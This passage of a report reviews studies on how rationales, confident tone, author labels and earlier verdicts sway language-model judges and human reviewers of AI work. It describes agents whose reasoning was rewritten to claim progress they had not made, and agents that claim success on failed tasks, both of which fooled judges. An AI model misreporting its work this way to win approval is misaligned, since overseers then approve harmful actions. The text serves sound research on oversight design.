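Before relying on a critic, a designer can test it by planting errors in a set of plans and comparing its miss and false-alarm rates with those of the reviewer working alone. If the critic does no better, the money is probably better spent on a stronger reviewer. In the Qwen3.5 experiment, switching to the larger judge raised the score without a critic from 0.66 to 0.80 and cut the gain from the critic's opening by three quarters.

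## How far a rationale sways language-model judges

The model of blind review given earlier depends on *c*, the probability of conforming. Debate experiments can't isolate *c*, because an opposing argument also gives the judge new facts. A cleaner test keeps the work the same and changes only the words around it, so any consistent change in the verdicts comes from those words. Researchers published several such tests on language-model judges in 2026.

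One study uses "false positive" for a failed task that the judge approved, and another uses it for sound code that the judge flagged. Below, the first counts towards the miss rate and the second towards the false-alarm rate, as in earlier sections.

### Invented progress and a confident tone

*Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) describes an experiment on 800 recorded runs of AI agents that use websites for tasks such as booking a room or finding a pair of shoes. Nine language models, all released in 2024 or 2025, judged whether each run succeeded after seeing the task, the agent's actions, screenshots of the pages and the reasoning the agent wrote before each action. The published rates correspond to 440 successes and 360 failures.

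The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the agent's reasoning without changing the actions or screenshots. Two of the five rewriting styles only made the agent sound more confident or more deliberate. The other three added false content, in which the agent claimed progress it had not made, blamed the website for faults that had not occurred, or redefined the task so that its actions seemed to satisfy it.

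In one run the user wanted a hot-spring package starting on 30 March, and the agent clicked 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the run as failed because the date was wrong. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to claim that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed it, Gemini passed the run, although the wrong click was still on the record. In the disk-space case, a reviewer could similarly read "I have verified the backup" and approve the deletion despite having a log of the failed backup.

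Invented progress raised the miss rate the most, by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and for GLM-4.1V, a small open model. A confident tone alone added 5 to 10 points, and a deliberate tone had less effect. The table shows four of the judges. Its last column gives the value of *c* that would produce the same rise in the conformity model.

| Judge | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, original reasoning | Miss rate, invented progress | Implied *c* |
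|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20% | 6% | 14% | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 16% | 23% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 29% | 56% | 0.39 |
| Pixtral-12B | 9% | 42% | 78% | 0.62 |

These judges had similar overall scores on the original runs, so a designer could not have predicted the difference from those scores alone. The miss rate is a better guide here, since the judges that already approved the most failures were also the most easily swayed.

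If the agent invents progress only when it fails, the increase means that GPT-4o got worse at telling good work from bad. It would approve more bad work and no more good work, and its J would fall from 0.62 to 0.35. If the agent described every run in the same glowing way, GPT-4o might also approve some successes it had wrongly rejected, and part of the change would be leniency. The experiment measured only the effect on failures.

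The test may seem artificial because no agent wrote those inflated accounts. In a smaller experiment, the researchers told one copy of an agent to report problems plainly and another copy to sound confident and play problems down. The copies succeeded about equally often on 50 tasks, but the judges put the confident copy's success rate 20 to 23 points above its true rate.

Several remedies reduced the effect, but none eliminated it. When the judge was warned to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly, invented progress raised the miss rate by 3 points instead of 7.5 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, by 18 instead of 27 for GPT-4o, and by 32 instead of 36 for Pixtral. Taking a majority vote of 32 GPT-4o verdicts instead of 4 reduced the effect by about a tenth. Replacing the screenshots with written captions reduced it from 27 points to 17.5 for GPT-4o,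 so difficulty reading screenshots explains only part of the problem.

The stronger defences also made judges reject 10 to 20 percentage points more of the real successes. The researchers conclude that such defences mostly change how strict a judge is, without improving its ability to tell real progress from invented progress.

### What the original reasoning was worth

Hiding the reasoning would remove the problem altogether, and *Gaming the Judge* tests this on the original, unaltered runs. The judges still saw the task, the actions and the screenshots, but most recognised fewer of the real successes. The largest drop was about 13 points, for o4-mini. Precision, the share of approved runs that had really succeeded, hardly improved. Judges probably missed more successes because an action such as "click element 147" means little to a judge who doesn't know what the agent was trying to do.

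Blinding made the judges stricter and worse at telling success from failure. If o4-mini's precision stayed the same, its miss rate fell from about 6% to 5%, its false-alarm rate rose from 20% to 33%, and J fell from 0.74 to about 0.62.

o4-mini would have a slightly higher J with the reasoning (0.66) than without it (0.62), even if the agent invented progress in every failed run. But it would also approve 14% of the failures instead of 5%, which may matter more than J when deletions can't be undone. GPT-4o, by contrast, lost 27 points of J when the agent invented progress, while no judge lost more than about 13 points of recall when the reasoning was hidden. Hiding the reasoning from GPT-4o would therefore improve its J if the agent invented progress in more than about half of the failed runs, and perhaps in fewer.

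The agent wrote this text to plan its next action, whereas a proposer writes a rationale to win approval for a finished plan. A rationale might therefore contain more persuasion and less of the step-by-step explanation that helped these judges.

### Authors, instructions and earlier verdicts

Besides reasons, a reviewer reads information such as who wrote the work or what an earlier check concluded. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw, varying only a sentence or two of the request. The models date from late 2024 to early 2026 and include GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test set has 435 flawed pieces of C and C++ code and 435 sound counterparts.

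| What changed | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| The author | A principal security engineer, formerly at Google's Project Zero | A newly hired junior developer |
| The task | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines |
| An earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | It marked the code VULNERABLE |

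Each kind of change also had a second wording. The gap in detection between the reassuring and alarming versions averaged 33% of the model's detection under a neutral request when the task wording changed, 24% when the earlier verdict changed and 18% when the author changed.

The wording of a reviewer's instructions can affect how many flaws it finds. One version told the model that correctly identifying safe code prevents unnecessary delays, which is true and seems harmless, but it cut detection by 25 points on average. A sentence about the damage from a missed flaw changed almost nothing, probably because models asked to look for flaws already behave as if missing one were serious.

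Some models moved against the suggestion. GPT 5.2 flagged 81% of the flawed code when told that an analysis had marked the code VULNERABLE, compared with about 90% under the neutral request. The author's seniority can also change individual verdicts while a reviewer's error rates stay level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged almost the same share of flawed code for the senior author as for the junior one, but when the author changed from senior to junior, 12 flawed pieces went from safe to vulnerable and 15 went from vulnerable to safe.

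Claude did respond to an earlier verdict.

| What Claude Sonnet 4.6 read | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier verdict | 27% | 63% | 0.10 |
| Marked SAFE | 39% | 51% | 0.10 |
| Marked VULNERABLE | 11% | 84% | 0.06 |

The same pattern held across all 48 combinations of model and wording. For each extra percentage point of flawed code that a model caught, it flagged about one more percentage point of sound code. Precision stayed mostly around 0.5. Shahriar and colleagues compare the wording to a volume knob because it changes how willing a model is to call code vulnerable without making the model better at recognising vulnerable code.

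These judges discriminated poorly to begin with, so their results do not show that such words never harm discrimination. Under the neutral request, J ranged from about −0.01 to 0.12 across the eight models, and random guessing also gives a precision of 0.5 on an evenly split test set. The web-agent judges started with a J of 0.49 or more, and invented progress could lower it considerably.

Relying on context isn't always a mistake. A junior author or a failed check could be a reason to look harder. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a harder look at sound code would find nothing wrong, so it would not explain the rise in false alarms. But a careful judge who can't tell from the code whether it is sound should give some weight to a reliable earlier verdict against it, and will then flag more sound code as well as more flawed code.

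Their better evidence is the flaws the models reported. GPT 5.2 called nine flawed pieces vulnerable only after reading that a distinguished engineer had written them. It identified the real flaw in two and part of it in two more. In the other five it described a problem that did not exist, so those verdicts were right by luck.

The words had the most influence where the code was hardest to judge. An author's reputation changed detection by about 17 points for flaws that a model can find only by following the program's logic, compared with 9 for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Plans such as the deletion probably resemble the harder group, because the command doesn't show whether a billing job still reads the table.

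Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a reviewer first decide whether the code is secure without reading the author's description, then use the description to decide whether the code does what it is meant to do. They have not tested this.

### An assurance that names the risk

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite, because a false assurance raised some judges' scores. Six models each judged 497 real source files, 247 with a known security flaw and 250 in which developers had fixed the flaw. Each model judged every file under five wordings. One was neutral, two suggested a flaw and two suggested that the code was safe. The stronger wording in each pair also named the type of flaw, so the strong assurance said that the file was free of, for example, SQL injection.

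| Judge | Misses, neutral | False alarms, neutral | J | Misses, strong assurance | False alarms, strong assurance | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6% | 95.7% | 0.02 | 24.5% | 54.9% | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3% | 88.0% | 0.08 | 11.2% | 71.2% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 92.8% | 0.03 | 20.6% | 66.4% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.2% | 95.2% | 0.02 | 46.2% | 49.2% | 0.05 |
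| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.6% | 68.4% | 0.00 | 91.5% | 5.2% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 96.8% | 0.00 | 96.4% | 2.0% | 0.02 |

GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, flagged nearly every file under the neutral wording and passed nearly every file after the assurance. Only its strictness changed, and its verdicts were useless in both cases.

The two Claude 4.5 models, from late 2025, also flagged nearly everything under the neutral wording, so their J was close to zero and could hardly fall. The researchers checked by hand whether each detection named the real flaw. For Sonnet 4.5, 42% of detections did so under the neutral wording and 59% after the strong assurance. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that Sonnet found the real flaw in about 41% of the flawed files before the assurance and 44% after it. The same calculation gives 52% and 55% for Opus 4.5. The assurance removed many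 mistaken or irrelevant complaints without reducing the useful detections.

Naming the flaw probably explains much of this. A file of 700 lines can contain several defects, and about a quarter of the flags the researchers examined on fixed files pointed to real but unrelated bugs. Even a false statement such as "no SQL injection here" identifies the defect in question. A vague assurance that the code was secure left J at 0.04 for Sonnet and 0.07 for Opus. But naming the flaw was not enough by itself, since the strong warning also named it and the models still flagged almost everything.

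J can mislead when a judge is this strict. Sonnet's d′ rose from about 0.23 to 0.57 and Opus's from 0.54 to 0.66, but with some 250 files of each kind, either change could be due to chance. The safest reading is that the assurance made both models more lenient, which helped because they had been far too strict.

For the disk-space plan, this is a further reason to prefer a specific claim such as "no program still reads the table" to "this is safe". A specific claim can still do harm, as the misses in the results table show. In a separate test on complete code-review tools, misleading text suppressed detection, and redacting the change's description and other accompanying text restored it.

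### Stated confidence

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, suggests that language-model judges penalize a proposer's doubt more than they reward a claim such as "95% sure this is safe". The researchers added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to 2,000 answers to factual questions, then had five judges from 2023 and 2024 mark them against a reference answer.

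GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they carried no phrase expressing confidence or doubt, but only 73.7% when they expressed doubt. Doubt also raised the share of wrong answers it caught from 82.1% to 88.6%. Most of this shift came from GPT-4o becoming stricter, but it also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as J fell from 0.75 to 0.62 and d′ from about 2.4 to 1.8. On answers by another system, J hardly changed. Confident phrases did not change GPT-4o's J, and several judges marked confident answers down slightly.

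GPT-4-turbo was nearly unaffected, while the small Llama 3 model accepted 95% of the correct answers that were phrased plainly and 48% of those phrased with doubt. Nine people who marked a sample of the same answers scored about 87% regardless of phrasing. The judges were given the correct answer, so they had no reason to treat tone as evidence. A reviewer without it might reasonably do so if the proposer expresses more doubt when it is wrong. The study did not test confidence stated as a number, such as "95%".

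Judges can similarly penalize agents that admit failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines runs in which an agent claimed success although the task had failed. Judges including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave worse scores when the agent used the language of failure than when it asserted success, regardless of what had happened. They also treated a long series of actions as a sign of completion.

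The best judge, Sonnet 4.5, reached an AUROC of 0.640. This is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen failure as worse than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. Giving Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification changed its AUROC to 0.632, and reasoning models did no better. Strictness can't explain these results, since AUROC doesn't depend on where the judge sets its cut-off.

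Penalizing the proposer for expressing doubt gives it another reason to hide problems with its plan. In the staged protocol, the case manager could reduce the penalty by rewriting the proposer's admission about the finance spreadsheet as a question ("Does the finance spreadsheet read this table?") before the reviewer sees it.

### Judges that can check for themselves

All these judges worked from a fixed set of material. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) instead tested judges that could run code, inspect files and query databases before ruling on whether an agent had completed its task. The tests, run in November, used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B as judges.

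Each judge first ruled on a case three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then added a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the judge and task set, the note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts.

In one case, an agent had moved a database table of 200 rows. The judge counted the rows and found all 200, but failed the run because of the note. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. In 67–75% of the cases involving the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated properly, stated the right conclusion and then deferred. The open models also stopped checking too early or invented evidence.

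The Claude judges deferred more often when they had investigated longer, so telling a reviewer to look harder is unlikely to solve the problem. The pattern doesn't necessarily mean that checking made them more gullible, since difficult cases take longer and may leave more room for doubt.

Brown and colleagues also varied the note, using Sonnet 4.6. A note that asserted a fault moved the judge far more than one that asked it to check for the fault. Notes from a "domain expert" had more effect than notes from an earlier AI judge, and notes that said "definitely" had more effect than notes that said "might". Naming a source that asserted nothing had about as much effect as filler text of the same length. A note in the standing instructions or at the end of the prompt had about twice the effect of the same line in the middle of the agent's record, so where a designer puts an earlier verdict or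 a rationale also matters.

On four of the five task sets, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. Proposers claim success, so this is mildly reassuring for plan review.

Adding one line that warned that any earlier verdict might be unreliable worked best. For Sonnet 4.6, it cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues stress this loss and argue for teaching judges to weigh earlier verdicts instead of ignoring them. Still, a reasonably good judge does clearly better with the warning. Without it, a judge that gets 80 out of 100 cases right alone would lose about 14 correct verdicts to the note and gain 6. With it, the judge would lose 4 and gain 2 or 3.

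The figures of 18% and 30% are also rough estimates of *c* for a judge that can check the evidence, and the warning lowers them to 5% and 12%. The conformity model uses one value of *c* for all cases, but here the judge gave way more often when it had been wrong. The estimates apply to a supposed expert who always contradicted the judge with a confident verdict. A proposer arguing for its own plan may carry less authority.

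The Claude judges usually reached the right conclusion before abandoning it, so a designer could try to record that conclusion before they do. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a version of this on five small open models from 2023 and 2024. The judges compared pairs of summaries that one model had written to say the same thing in different words. The summaries were labelled as coming from different kinds of system. In one condition, the judge first had to write notes on each summary, with quotations, and could not change them afterwards. It then scored and ranked the summaries from the notes alone.

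When the researchers swapped the labels and later revealed the true ones, ordinary judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases, compared with 5–22% for judges with locked notes. Rewriting one summary in a more assertive tone moved 4–11% of the ordinary judges' verdicts towards it, but at most 2% of verdicts from locked notes. Asking the judge to reason through a list of criteria without locking anything increased the effect of tone to 8–14%. The models are weak by current standards and the results have no confidence intervals, so the evidence supports staged disclosure only modestly.

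Tapwal and colleagues also examined the judges' explanations in cases where a false label had not changed the verdict. Mistral-7B's explanations still leaned towards the label's description about 43% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B's about 25–35%. The other three models' explanations rarely did. A judge may therefore fit its stated reasons to a cue, just as GPT 5.2 described flaws that did not exist. This supports the staged protocol's rule that a reviewer changing its verdict must name a check, not just give a reason.

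None of these controlled tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (September 2026) tested a newer judge, GPT-6 Sol, on customer-service conversations. In one, the agent identified the customer, obtained confirmation and made all three requested changes correctly, and the benchmark's check scored it a success. GPT-6 Sol failed it because the agent had repeatedly sent a message and used a tool in the same turn, which the policy forbade. The benchmark counts that verdict as a false alarm, but GPT-6 Sol was applying a rule that the outcome check did not enforce. The researchers did not vary the wording around the work, so the example shows that the judge was strict but not how easily a rationale would sway it.

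## How far a proposed answer sways human reviewers

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65.

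An AI's answer, unlike a number from a wheel, often contains useful information, so people who move towards it may not be making a mistake. Researchers therefore have to test whether moving towards it improves people's decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which participants read pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants anchored on the score, but their decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions the racial disparity in those decisions widened.

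### A verdict with and without reasons

Even in blind review, the reviewer usually knows that the proposer approves of the plan, because the proposer submitted it. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that separated the effect of an AI's verdict from the effect of its reasons. At MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-purpose projects, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries to a 2024 challenge on global health equity. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI help, GPT-4's verdict alone, or the verdict with a written rationale.

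Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they saw GPT-4's recommendation, with or without its reasons. Adding the reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass or objected on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, screeners followed GPT-4 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, so the reasons had the most influence where screeners were least able to check them. Experts responded the same way as other screeners, although "expert" here meant someone connected with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer.

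Screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's factual objections overrode them more often, especially when the objections came with reasons. Close reading may make people more sceptical, but people who already doubt a recommendation may also click more.

The same team's *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) covers 3,002 screening decisions. People followed GPT-4 more when it gave reasons, but their decisions were no better than those of people who saw only its verdict. Both groups did better than people working alone. In a 2026 version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), only the verdict without reasons improved decisions. The versions disagree about whether reasons cancelled the gain from the verdict, but neither shows any benefit from adding them. Decisions counted as better if they were closer to the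 judgement of four experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post by the consultancy Okoone. That is a weaker standard than whether the projects succeeded.

Screeners who read the reasons also had a lower miss rate, advancing fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but a higher false-alarm rate, rejecting more entries that the experts would have advanced. The same shift happens when a reviewer becomes stricter.

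In Okoone, screeners who never saw GPT-4's verdict agreed with it 54% of the time, compared with about 75% in both groups that saw it. In the conformity model, that increase corresponds to a *c* of (0.75 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.46. Some of this deference was justified, since seeing the verdict alone improved decisions. But nearly all of the increase came from the verdict rather than the reasons, so hiding the reasons would leave most of it in place.

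In the experiment, GPT-4's reasons were most influential when it recommended rejection, whereas in plan review the proposer argues for approval. Similarly, in tests on AI judges that could check the evidence, false claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on most tasks. If people respond the same way, a proposer's rationale may sway them less than this experiment suggests, and a critic's objection may sway them more.

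### Reasons for right and wrong answers

Explanations seem to make people rely more on whatever answer they accompany. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. The AI was right in 73% of cases. When it was right, its explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, and when it was wrong, they lowered it. DHInsights (2026) reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions with different kinds of AI help, including a bare prediction and a language model's written explanation. According to the report, the results suggest that explaining an AI's recommendation may sometimes do more harm than good.

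Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked for features of an answer that might help people tell whether it is correct. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants treated contradictions as a warning sign and looked for sources to verify details.

The researchers then gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. They prepared the answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and varied whether each one was correct, included an explanation or linked to sources.

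| Feature of the answer | Effect on reliance when the answer was right | Effect on reliance when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Increased | Increased |
| Links to sources | Increased, but by less | Decreased |
| Explanation that contradicted itself | Not applicable | Lower than with a consistent explanation or none |

Both explanations and sources made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is a concern for reviewers, who may most need to ask one just after reading a reassuring account.

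The result on sources supports having a rationale point to evidence. In the disk-space example, "the backup log is at this location" should help more than an account of why the backup must be fine. The result on contradictions supports showing the rationale, because a reviewer has to read it to notice that the proposer contradicts itself. The proposer might claim in one place that all the data have migrated and in another that the last batch is still running. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these arose by accident. The questions they accompanied may have been easier to get right.

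People also weigh the effort of checking. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Helena Vasconcelos describes an experiment where people could check an AI's reading comprehension by doing the task themselves or by examining its summary and explanation. Both took about as much effort, so it didn't surprise her that people accepted the AI's decision. She expects people to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. The same reasoning applies to factorisation, where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

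An explanation can also make people overrule an AI more often without improving their judgment. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study co-authored by Maria De-Arteaga in which participants were 4.5 points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant information. They did so because they suspected bias, but the additional overrides were no more accurate.

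### Averages over many experiments

If explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, the two effects should partly cancel in an average. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined experiments on AI systems that explain their outputs and found a small average gain. People with an explained AI answer did better than people without help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who saw the AI's answer alone (7,706 participants). Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

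These explanations mostly describe how a model reached its output, for example by marking the details that influenced a prediction. A proposer's rationale is an argument for a conclusion, so Haag's average is only indirect evidence about rationales.

People may use explanations better once they learn when the AI is wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, looking at whether participants were told the correct answer after each case (outcome feedback). It measured synergy, which is the performance of a person with AI minus that of the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Synergy is expressed in standard deviations, and a positive value means the combination beat both.

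| Conditions | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI gave explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The ranges are 95% credible intervals. According to the abstract, explanations increase synergy only when people can learn from feedback, but the estimates only partly support this. Combinations with explanations and no feedback clearly did worse than the better partner alone. The estimate with feedback is positive, but it rests on 24 results and its interval includes zero. The interval for the difference between the two estimates, 0.60, just reaches zero.

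Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned participants to receive it or not. The studies with feedback could therefore differ from the rest in other ways, although the direction of the result did not change when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the factors considered in the original meta-analysis.

People who review real plans get poor feedback. If a reviewer approves the deletion and a monthly billing job fails three weeks later, someone may or may not trace the failure back to that approval. If the reviewer rejects a safe deletion, nobody finds out that it was safe. Reviewers would therefore learn about some of their misses and almost none of their false alarms.

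### Answering first

People might depend less on an AI if they had to think before accepting its answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with three designs they called cognitive forcing functions. Participants using them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong answers than people who immediately saw the AI's answer with an explanation, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The main comparison pooled the three designs, so it doesn't show how much answering first helps on its own.

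In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues isolated the effect of answering before seeing the AI's answer, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Answering first seems to have reduced their reliance on the AI in general without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A recorded first verdict is still useful to a designer because it makes later changes visible. Reviewers following the staged protocol for plan review record one for this purpose, then name the check behind each change.

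Another approach is to give people the evidence but not the AI's answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer, an AI that gave only an explanation, and a "hypothesis-driven" design that let people weigh the evidence for each possible answer. People who saw only an explanation relied less on the AI when it was wrong than people who saw a recommendation. But they also failed to follow it in 41% of the cases where it was right, compared with 18% for people who saw a recommendation. With the hypothesis-driven design, people failed to follow the AI in 24% of the cases where it was right, and they took no longer than people who saw a recommendation.

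Under the hypothesis-driven design, a reviewer of the deletion would see the evidence that a usable copy exists alongside the evidence that none does. This resembles the second stage of the staged protocol.

### Writing down a reason for each decision

The evidence for written justification is stronger. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a comparison of 129 students on a data science course. Each student drafted a short proposal, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions, four of which the researchers had designed to be flawed. One cited an invented theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an invalid conclusion and one suggested a structure unsuited to a proposal. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

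| | Decision only | Decision with written justification |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted (miss rate) | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions rejected (false-alarm rate) | 19% | 14% |
| J | 0.16 | 0.45 |

Both error rates fell, so the students who wrote justifications were better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just stricter. By the standard formula, d′, which measures this ability, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3.

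Students who had to write justifications still accepted four in ten flawed suggestions, and many of their justifications were superficial or showed gaps in subject knowledge. Tao and colleagues say that the experiment establishes the effect of the requirement but not how it works. Writing may have helped mostly by slowing students down. If so, the benefit could fade when a reviewer has to write a reason for every plan all day and starts pasting the same sentence.

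The students also had only eight decisions to make. A designer could keep the burden low by asking for a justification only when the plan is hard to undo, and by rejecting any that doesn't mention a specific check. For example, the designer could accept "I restored 50 rows from last night's backup and they matched" but not "The backup looks fine."

### Money and "I don't know"

Besides approving or rejecting a plan, a reviewer can question the requester, run another test or pass the plan to someone better placed to judge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether an AI's answer makes people stop using such an option. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

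The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so deferring to it would rarely have produced the right answer. If its advice had been good, following it would have been sensible, and deference would have been hard to tell from good judgement.

In the third experiment, some participants could request the AI's advice and others could not. Some in each group earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. They lost nothing by declining to answer, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong.

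| Third experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

People with AI were more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer slightly more often and got more answers right. But they still declined about a fifth as often as people who had the same money at stake and no AI. Having money at stake raised the rate of declining by a few points with or without AI, though the researchers had predicted a smaller effect with AI. AI lowered the rate by about 30 points.

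In the second experiment, with no money at stake, people's average stated confidence rose from 30 to 76 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. A reviewer's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a plan needs further review.

In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the results were close to those of the third, where people had to ask for it. Buçinca and her colleagues used this kind of request as one way to slow people down, but having to press a button seems to do little to deter people who want an answer.

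These experiments tested how people respond to unreliable advice they cannot check, on questions with trivial consequences, so they don't show how often people defer to an AI in general. In research by Shaw and Nave, participants could work out the answers themselves. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes the first study, in which people solved seven logic puzzles that invite a wrong intuitive answer, some with a chatbot to consult. Across 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to figures quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Marcoccia and colleagues add that neither money nor time pressure eliminated the pattern.

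With the disk-space plan, a reviewer who would have asked the finance team about its spreadsheet may read "no program still reads the table" and see no need to ask. Requiring reviewers to ask before any approval would protect against this better than a bonus for correct decisions.

### Why a swayed reviewer can look more accurate

In the conformity model, reviewers who deferred to a proposer whose plans were usually good became more accurate overall, even though they approved more bad plans. At the extreme, a reviewer who is right 70% of the time could reach 95% accuracy by always adopting the answers of an AI that is right 95% of the time, but the review would then contribute nothing.

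The figures from Khanna and colleagues show how strongly average accuracy favours explanations when the AI is usually right. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right, which adds 4.6 points to overall accuracy. The loss in the other 27% would have to exceed 17 points to cancel that. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the gain stayed the same, the loss would have to exceed 119 points, which is impossible, so overall accuracy would favour explanations even if they made people miss every one of the AI's errors.

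A reviewer's job is to catch the proposer's bad plans. Suppose one plan in 100 is bad and the reviewers perform like the students who wrote justifications. They would stop the bad plan 59% of the time and reject about 14 of the 99 good ones, for an accuracy of about 86%, while approving everything would be 99% accurate. The reviewers would still be useful if approving a bad plan did more than about 23 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which is likely for a deletion with no backup. If they performed like the students who wrote no justification, approving a bad plan would have to do more than about 54 times as much harm.

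People are also less inclined to check an AI's work when its errors are rare. In research reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that the more reliable an AI becomes, the harder and more expensive it is to motivate people to oversee it. An HBS AI Institute article on Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters similarly concludes that how well people and AI perform together may not improve in step with the AI's accuracy.

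Most of the experiments above may therefore understate the problem. The AI was wrong in 27% of the medical cases, half of the writing suggestions and nearly all of the film questions. Someone who reviews a competent agent's work, such as a programmer approving its commands, would see far fewer errors and so have more reason to expect the next plan to be fine. Radiologists who see an AI's marks on screening images are in a similar position, because cancers are rare in those images.

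When bad plans are rare, ordinary records contain too few of them to measure a reviewer's miss rate precisely. If one plan in 100 is bad, 1,000 reviewed plans contain about ten bad ones. A reviewer who approves three of those ten has an observed miss rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the designer planted 200 bad plans and the reviewer approved 30% of them, the interval would be roughly 24% to 37%. The designer could also tell the reviewer right after each planted case whether the verdict was correct, feedback that real plans seldom provide.

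## Second readers in breast screening who do or do not see the first opinion

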